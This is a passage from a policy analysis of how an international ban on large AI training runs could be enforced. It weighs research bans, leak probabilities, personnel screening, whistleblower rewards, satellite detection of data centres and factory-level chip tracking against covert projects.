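If k is 1, a tenth of the effort gives a tenth of the speed. If k is 0.5, it still gives about a third, because many researchers were duplicating each other's work or pursuing less promising ideas. The table shows how many years a requirement of 10^25 FLOP would then take to fall to 10^24.

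| Yearly gain before the ban | 10% of effort, k = 1 | 1% of effort, k = 1 | 10% of effort, k = 0.5 | 1% of effort, k = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 21 | 210 | 6.6 | 21 |
| 6× | 13 | 129 | 4.1 | 13 |
| 16× | 8.3 | 83 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| 60× | 5.6 | 56 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The estimates range from less than two years to two centuries, so they are little help in choosing a limit. But they show that a research ban could matter more than the exact FLOP limit. If progress is normally 3× a year and a ban cuts research effort to 10 percent, the ban would add about 4 to 19 years. At that normal rate, raising or lowering the training limit tenfold changes the time by only about two years.

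Scher calls his guess speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. The calculation also assumes smooth progress, but a single idea can bring years' worth of progress at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. About half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, half the number a group could keep unregistered. If AI agents can do the research, the number of willing people will also matter less.

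Secrecy would hinder a covert project, though. Groups that break the ban can't easily publish or compare results, so each would benefit mainly from its own research. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work.

### Biological assistance

Help with making biological weapons is one of the strongest candidates for a capability that becomes dangerous at a fixed level, however far the frontier has moved. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Scher and colleagues also name biological weapons as a possible case in which attack takes few resources and defence is infeasible.

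GPQA Diamond scores roughly measure how much science open-weight models know. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent, using a base model pre-trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. About 14 months later, Arcee's Trinity-Large-Thinking scored 76.3 percent with about 40 percent of that compute. This implies that compute efficiency improved by roughly 2.2× per year, near the bottom of the estimates, although Arcee was not trying to minimize compute.

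A model that answers graduate-level science questions fairly well is therefore already free to download, and a company of thirty can train one with little more than 10^24 FLOP. But GPQA scores do not show whether open-weight models have passed a dangerous level, because GPQA is a written test that also covers physics and chemistry. A person trying to make a weapon would need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to notice and correct mistakes in the laboratory. To measure how much a model helps with that, researchers would have to compare novices with and without the model on safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty.

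If they have passed it, a limit on new training comes too late for this danger, and governments would have to rely on controls outside AI. If the level is somewhat higher, a ban would gain time, but how much would depend on the uncertain rates above.

A compute limit may also miss specialized models. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they make an exception for some biological tools. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the draft agreement's monitoring threshold.

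## Finding a hidden project through its people

Enforcing a limit on training compute requires finding the groups that ignore it. Inspectors can look for a group's computers or for its people, since a covert project still needs staff who know how to train a large model. Whether the search for people succeeds depends mostly on how many researchers inspectors would have to watch and how likely each project member is to talk.

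### The number of people to watch

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the 10^24 FLOP ban, estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They started from the contributors listed for six models.

| Model | Listed contributors |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 559 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 177 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 168 |
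| Total | 2,708 |

They then rounded up to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail to count. That allowance makes up nearly half of the 5,000 and is probably out of date. By September 2026 Anthropic alone had roughly 3,000 technical employees, though many of them don't train models. The lists also mix central and marginal contributors. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted 287 contributors to GPT-4, of whom OpenAI called 85 core.

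Scher and colleagues think that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier progress. They base this on one interview, in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute". That is one manager's opinion about who should lead a frontier project. A group copying a known recipe could manage with less experienced people, as Arcee did.

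They give no source for their figure of about 70,000 attendees at top AI conferences. That number must include many students and people in unrelated specialities. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a survey that found 22,400 people who had published at 21 leading AI conferences. In his later paper, Scher settled on tens of thousands as a reasonable size for the relevant population.

Some capable people work outside the leading laboratories. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) analysed the LinkedIn profiles of staff at 403 consulting firms with 3.27 million employees in *How much technical talent is there?* They estimated that about 1,100 had strong machine-learning research skills, with an 80 percent range of roughly 250 to 3,200. They also gave eight organizations a three-day research task, and three scored above 90 percent. But even very competent firms wanted an outside expert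 to choose the research direction, which fits the view that far fewer people can lead such work than can do it.

### What hiring leaves behind

A new team leaves traces in the job market. Several colleagues may resign within weeks of each other or get offers far above the usual pay. People who used to publish regularly may stop, and some may move to the same city. Scher suggests that governments could use financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and this kind of hiring.

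But lawful employers routinely produce the same traces, as Thinking Machines did by bringing together former OpenAI colleagues and Meta did with its pay offers. Moving abroad is a particularly weak sign, because about a third of the 22,400 conference authors in that survey worked outside the country where they had earned their doctorate. Safe Superintelligence, with its small staff, large funding and no released model, would look suspicious on almost every count, yet its founders announced it publicly at the start.

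A development ban would change how useful these signs are. In the first months, thousands of researchers would leave frontier work and stop publishing on it, so almost everyone would look suspicious. After a few years, a very high salary for someone who can stabilize a large training run would stand out more, because no lawful employer outside the approved projects would need that skill.

### The missing fission papers

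The best-known case of someone noticing that researchers had stopped publishing is that of Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who, according to the Nuclear Museum, had discovered spontaneous fission with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he came across recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume.

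Flyorov was right, but Soviet spies had already reported the project. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that intelligence sources reported the British and American effort shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, doubted the reports and, according to History Today's *Radioactive Leak*, suspected a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. A summary in the UMD Digital Archive credits both the scientists and the intelligence reports with prompting Stalin to start a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943. It is unclear how much Flyorov's letter contributed on its own.

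His method depended on conditions that a search for a small AI project would lack. A whole field had stopped publishing, and he knew it well enough to see that this was odd. If thirty AI researchers stopped publishing, their absence would go unnoticed among tens of thousands, especially since the leading companies already keep much of their work private. He also couldn't learn from the missing papers who was working on the bomb or where.

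### False alarms among 20,000 people

Suppose an authority watches 20,000 people, and 30 of them work on a covert project. It combines several signs into a screen that flags 80 percent of the project's members and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else:

true alarms = 0.80 × 30 = 24

false alarms = 0.02 × 19,970 ≈ 400

The screen correctly clears about 98 percent of innocent people, but only about 6 percent of those it flags belong to the project, because members are so rare, at one in 667. If the authority watched all 70,000 conference attendees to avoid missing anyone, it would get about 1,400 false alarms.

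An error rate of 2 percent may also be optimistic. Schons and colleagues tested their screen on CVs that two people had already rated. It found 79 percent of the qualified researchers and wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of the others, which in the example would mean nearly 1,500 false alarms. This was also an easier task than finding a hidden team, because people usually want their CVs to show their skills. Schons and colleagues call the screen an imperfect signal for a population of more than 3 million, and they used it to estimate totals for companies, not to accuse individuals. Their method could fail badly outside the kind of firm it was designed for, as when it estimated that Anthropic had only nine machine-learning researchers.

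An authority can do better by combining evidence. If it applies a second check with the same error rates to the 424 flagged people, about 19 members and 8 others remain, though the two checks together miss about 11 of the project's 30 members. The second check helps this much only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Somebody who joins a secretive but innocent start-up may stop publishing, get a large rise and move house all at once, so finding all three signs is little better evidence than finding one.

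Links between people help more, because the members of a project have to work together. Suppose the authority divided the 20,000 people into groups of 30 according to whom they have worked with. If false alarms fell at random, an innocent group would have about a 0.03 percent chance of containing five or more flagged people, so the authority should expect 0.2 such groups among all 667. A covert team that fell into a single group would have about 24 flagged members. Lawful start-ups would produce clusters too, but they can explain what they do, so inspectors could clear everyone at a start-up with one inquiry.

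A confirmed member's close professional contacts are more likely than other people to belong to the project. If 20 of the member's 200 closest contacts belong to it, the original screen would flag 16 of those 20 and only about 4 of the other 180. A tip from one person can therefore be more useful than years of watching the job market.

### The chance that somebody talks

If each person has the same independent chance p of revealing the project in a year, the chance of at least one leak among N people over t years is:

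P = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the project each year, a project of 30 people has a 45 percent chance of a leak within two years, and one of 300 people has over a 99 percent chance. The 1 percent rate is only an illustration, and much lower rates are possible.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to test popular conspiracy theories. He estimated a leak rate of about four in a million per person per year from scandals that had come to light. The table compares this with higher rates over two years.

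| Yearly chance per person | 30 people | 300 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 45% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 percent | 6% | 45% |
| 0.01 percent | 0.6% | 6% |
| 0.0004 percent (Grimes) | 0.02% | 0.2% |

At Grimes's rate, a conspiracy would need about 87,000 people to have an even chance of leaking within two years, but at 1 percent per person per year it would need only 35. So the model can't show whether a 30-person project would stay secret unless somebody knows the rate to within a factor of about ten.

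Grimes's formula differs slightly from the one above. As *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, his later paper on the same model, sets out, he turns the chance that anyone in the group leaks in a year into a constant hazard:

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The difference is negligible at his own rate. At 1 percent, his formula gives 41 percent for 30 people and 85 percent for 300, because the hazard in brackets cannot exceed one per year. His 2016 correction changed the equations for groups whose size varies but did not change his conclusions for groups of constant size.

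There are good reasons to doubt that his rate fits an AI project. The data leave out scandals that never came out, which makes leaks look more common than they are, but also count employees who never knew the secret, which makes leaks look rarer. Members of a covert project would all know they were breaking the law. Some might leak because they came to fear what they were building, while others might stay silent because confessing could send them to prison. Leaks also aren't independent, since a quarrel over money or a frightening test result can lead several people to leak at once.

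A team of this size can stay together. DeepSeek's Key Team of 31 appears to have done so for more than two years, though it was not hiding a project. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowing and interviews as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. They note that both would be less effective against a small, well-vetted group.

Suppliers and technicians add to the number of people who might talk. Baker and colleagues list construction workers, maintenance staff, chip suppliers and accountants among the people who might notice an undeclared data centre. If each member of a 30-person team had a 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a year, the risk of a leak over two years would be 45 percent. Adding 100 outsiders, each with a 0.1 percent annual chance of reporting it, would raise that risk to 55 percent. If AI agents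 cut the team to six, the two-year risk from the team alone would fall to 11 percent.

A leak also has to reach somebody who believes it. Beria had accurate reports in 1941 and suspected a trick.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Scher considers covert state projects and covert researchers with few resources. A rich private group falls between the two. The closest precedent is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make weapons of mass destruction in the 1990s. It reportedly amassed more than $1 billion in assets (Los Angeles Times, 2001). *The Aum Shinrikyo Report* describes how the cult recruited well-educated people from technical and scientific fields who were dissatisfied with their careers, and encouraged members to cut ties with family, friends and colleagues outside it.

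The Aum cult made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. CNAS (2011) reported that the two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill. The cult's biological weapons failed. Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, led a CNAS study for which his team interviewed former leaders of the cult. He found that it made repeated errors with biological agents, but was struck that its members "kept coming back to this". Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the effort the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered and also concludes that repeated failure did not deter the cult. Aum also looked into nuclear weapons but made no progress.

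Money and scientific degrees evidently weren't enough to make the cult competent in every field it tried. A covert AI project would face a similar problem if its researchers had never run a large training job, although failed runs would be less dangerous to them and much of the method is public.

Aum's secrecy was far from perfect, yet the government overlooked its weapons work for more than five years, a professor at Japan's National Defense Academy told the Los Angeles Times. During that time the cult's members committed kidnappings and murders, and they carried out the Matsumoto attack months before the one in Tokyo. The cult benefited from its status as a religion, bought ingredients through shell companies and infiltrated the police. But the newspaper also reported that most of the clues were in plain view and that police are bad at recognizing risks their training manuals don't describe.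 The leak formula counts a secret as lost once anyone reveals it, so it leaves out the chance that the authorities will miss the clues. Under a ban, a dedicated agency would at least know what to look for.

### Rewards, interviews and employment checks

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find a covert project. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, he and Lisa Thiergart also judged whistleblowing and interviews likely to be effective. They assumed well-resourced state projects, which would probably have far more members than a private group of 30.

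The main model for rewards is the program run by the SEC, the American securities regulator. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A covert AI project might have little money left to seize, so governments would probably have to fund the rewards themselves. Even an expensive scheme could be worthwhile, because it would target the most important number in the leak calculation, each team member's yearly chance of reporting the project. If rewards raised that chance from 0.1 to 1 percent, the chance of a tip from a team of 30 over two years would rise from 6 to 45 percent.

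Rewards can also tempt people to invent accusations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm a claim independently. Scher and colleagues would add ways to report anonymously, void any contract that forbids reporting, and offer asylum to informants and their families. The United States did something similar in 1992, when a law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other high technology.

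Baker and colleagues propose having companies regularly send staff to an inspector's office, so that an informant's visit doesn't stand out. This works only if inspectors know that the company exists and can make it cooperate. To find an unknown private project, they would have to rely on its members coming forward or on interviews with researchers they already watch.

The draft agreement provides for such interviews with people who used to do restricted research or now work in neighbouring fields. The researcher's own government could sit in to prevent abuse. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. But a guilty person can lie, and scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool. Scher thinks that even a weak signal could justify a closer look. Baker and colleagues advise against developing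 better lie detectors because governments could easily misuse them.

Inspectors could also keep track of where former frontier researchers work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent. Founded in 1994, it helped former Soviet nuclear scientists find peaceful work and gave them a reason to stay in contact with the outside world. A similar programme for AI researchers would leave fewer of them unemployed and angry, and might make them more willing to report an approach from a covert project.

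These measures would mainly affect people who have done nothing wrong. In the example of 20,000, an authority that interviewed everyone it flagged would question about 17 innocent researchers for each member of the project. Some would be working on medical software or on making AI safer, and might drop a lawful project to avoid suspicion. Scher warns that governments could also use these powers for political repression, for general surveillance or to suppress legitimate research. He considers whistleblower schemes the least intrusive option because they don't require the authorities to watch anyone. Interviews and employment records carry more risk. An authority could limit the harm by looking for other evidence when it flags someone and not penalizing anyone on the basis of a flag alone.

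## Finding a hidden project through its computers

AI agents can reduce the number of people a covert training project needs, but not the number of chips. Six people training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 need as much computing power as sixty would. The chips need a building, draw power day and night, and give off heat that has to be removed. Inspectors' chances of finding the chips depend largely on how many there are.

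### Signs visible from outside

Besides comparing the proposed limits on training compute, Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how a facility's visible signs fade as it gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centres at least this large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 worldwide |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | between 1,325 and 30,000 |
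| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary commercial air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers looks odd on a building that small. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would have drawn about 2 MW, well within the range that is harder to detect.

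The 10 MW figure is based on one open analysis. Joshua Clymer wrote a program that recognizes data centres in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below. Those four drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW, so the sample doesn't show whether the program can recognize sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Four misses are also weak evidence, because a program that recognizes 40 percent of small sites would still miss all four 13 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller facilities, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers.

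However, finding a data centre in a whole country is harder than recognizing one in a picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds commercial images good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to discovering unknown ones. For example, aerial photographs taken in early 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Memphis site, which had been offered permits for 15, but the photographers already knew where to look. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's search through satellite images, permits and other records had covered about 15 percent of the world's AI compute by November 2025. The search focused on the largest sites, and Epoch AI expected some others to be too obscure to find.

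All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can't fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal and stress that this part of their analysis is very uncertain. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful about infrared imaging, because the heat from AI chips is hard to mask. But a 1 MW site gives off a hundredth of the heat of a 100 MW site, so this method also works better for finding large sites.

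Newer chips also do more computing per megawatt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, cites an estimate that computing per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents could hold 41,000 with chips three years newer. A ban that kept private groups from getting new chips would prevent most of this increase.

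### Training time and cluster size

The number of chips a project needs depends on the size of the run and how long the group is willing to wait:

t = C / (N × 0.4 × 10^15)

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of H100-equivalents, and t is the time in seconds. The formula assumes that each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40 percent of it, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3. An inexperienced team would probably achieve a lower percentage.

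| Run | FLOP | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit in the draft ban by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.6 years | 95 days | 10 days | 23 hours |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 7.7 years | 281 days | 28 days | 3 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 396 years | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |

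A run the size of Grok 4's takes 40 years on 1,000 chips, so a group that wants to finish within a year needs tens of thousands of chips and tens of megawatts. Inspectors have a fair chance of finding such a site. A run the size of V3's takes about three months on 1,000 chips, which draw about 1 MW. V4-Flash, a much better model than V3, took even less pre-training compute. Searching for buildings is therefore much more useful against a group trying to match the frontier than against one that wants to reach a fixed capability level. As the compute needed for each level falls, 1,000 chips will be enough to reach more of them.

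The table covers only an uninterrupted final run, so it understates how long a project would need its chips. At the companies Denain and Wu examined, final runs took 10 to 23 percent of spending on R&D compute. At that share, a V3-sized project on 1,000 chips would take 14 months to 2.6 years. Arcee, which copied much of its design, spent perhaps a quarter to a half of its budget on the final run. At that share, the project would take six months to a year. Post-training would add little time if the group did only as much as DeepSeek did for R1, but extensive reinforcement learning could add far more. The table also leaves out failed runs, repairs and the computing used to generate synthetic data.

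A group could use fewer chips and wait longer, but that would give its members more time to leak the project.

### The worldwide chip count

Inspectors could also start with the total number of AI chips and try to locate them. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million, and a mix of smaller and unknown owners holds 3.36 million. The total probably counts H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's supply.

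Epoch AI's *Methodology* says these figures come from estimating total sales, dividing them among the largest buyers using financial reports and analysts' estimates, and assigning the remainder to "Other". Epoch AI did not track individual chips. Its *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and national laboratories among the owners in the "Other" category, so most of the untraced chips are probably in lawful and fairly public use.

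Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the missing chips and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster. That ceiling is very rough, because a single error in Epoch AI's data was about as large. According to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from "Other". The mistake had inflated the category by about a million H100-equivalents.

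Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is or who uses it, either. Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, although that company at least knows its customer. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents is 0.005 percent of the 20.2 million, far too small to show up in such estimates. The count is also dated, because it covers chips sold up to the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

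### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Small clusters are hard to find once they are running, but every advanced chip comes from one of a few factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory they need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips.

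A tracking system could work like this:

1. Inspectors at the factory record every AI chip.
2. They follow it through testing, packaging and delivery to a registered data centre.
3. Cameras and repeated counts confirm that it stays there.
4. The authorities refuse transfers to unregistered sites and halt production at any factory they can't monitor.

The system counts each chip separately, so a missing batch of 1,000 shows up as 1,000 missing entries, even if the chips end up in an ordinary building. Inspectors also don't have to visit thousands of irrelevant sites, since most data-centre work isn't AI. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that other work used more than 80 percent of data-centre power.

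Future chips might also report their own location. A trusted server would send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance d has an upper limit:

d ≤ c × t / 2

In this formula, c is the speed of light and t is the time for the message to go out and back. A reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the area, which might be enough to show that a chip has left the country. Scher and Thiergart warn that this probably requires more secure chips than those now on sale.

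The largest gap in factory tracking is the chips already sold. A ban would require owners to declare them, but somebody would have to find the undeclared ones by other means. Untracked chips would eventually fail, and their owners would struggle to replace them. But the chips could last for years, and a V3-sized run takes only months.

Smuggling to China gives some idea of how many chips get past weaker controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there in violation of American export rules, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000. Epoch AI's median guess was that investigators had noticed about a quarter of the diverted chips, but it thought the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

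Trade records can expose large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But 1,000 H100s at $30,000 each would account for less than 1 percent of that gap.

These figures probably overstate how many chips would escape under a ban that both countries enforced, because the export rules are American and reselling the chips inside China is legal. Also, nobody tracks each chip from the factory.

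Decentralized training weakens site searches in particular. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each do the work of one with 100,000. Each draws about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes use, so all fall below the 10 MW needed for satellites to detect them well. The formula for lost efficiency given earlier implies that the split would require about 1.8 times as much compute. The largest known run of this kind used less than a fifth of V3's pre-training compute, so nobody has yet shown that the method works at frontier scale.

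Tracking chips from the factory is more reliable, because 100,000 missing chips would leave a gap in the register wherever they were. It would fail if people could pool enough gaming chips, which these schemes don't track. Scher and Thiergart expect that informants or intelligence agencies would notice an attempt to collect so many.

### Companies, rich individuals and criminal groups

People who expect inspectors to catch a private project mostly rely on combining several methods. Three independent methods that each have a 30 percent chance of finding the project would together find it 66 percent of the time. Wasil and colleagues make this argument for combining satellites, informants, energy data, customs records and bank reports. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that combining methods helps, but point out that a smaller facility gives off weaker signals of nearly every kind. If each method's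 chance falls to 5 percent, the three together would find the project only 14 percent of the time.

The two sides also assume different opponents. Scher and Thiergart planned for well-resourced governments. They think companies are less capable of deceiving inspectors and more likely to have whistleblowers, and that watching data centres might be enough for rules within one country. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only the size of the facility, not who owns it. A private group is probably worse than a government at hiding a site of a given size, but it may need only a much smaller one.

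A company that already trains models would probably be the easiest to catch. It bought its chips openly, its suppliers and accountants have records of them, and inspectors would visit its data centres from the start. It could still misuse chips that inspectors know about, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring to work in that case, since inspectors can cut the power if they aren't satisfied.

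Whether inspectors would find a rich individual's project depends a good deal on when the chips were bought. A thousand H100s cost about $30 million, which many people could afford. Under a working tracking system, a new purchase would be entered in the register, and a bank could report the large payment. Someone who already owned undeclared chips would avoid both, and inspectors might then have to rely on an informant.

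Criminal groups are less likely to be deterred by the law, and some have experience with illegal trade. Press investigations cited by Epoch AI found a vendor in the Chinese grey market who described a single order of 2,000 chips, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3. But sellers in that market advertised to customers in a country where the resale was legal. A criminal group under an international ban would have to buy from people who could earn a reward for reporting it, and would still need someone who could train a large model.
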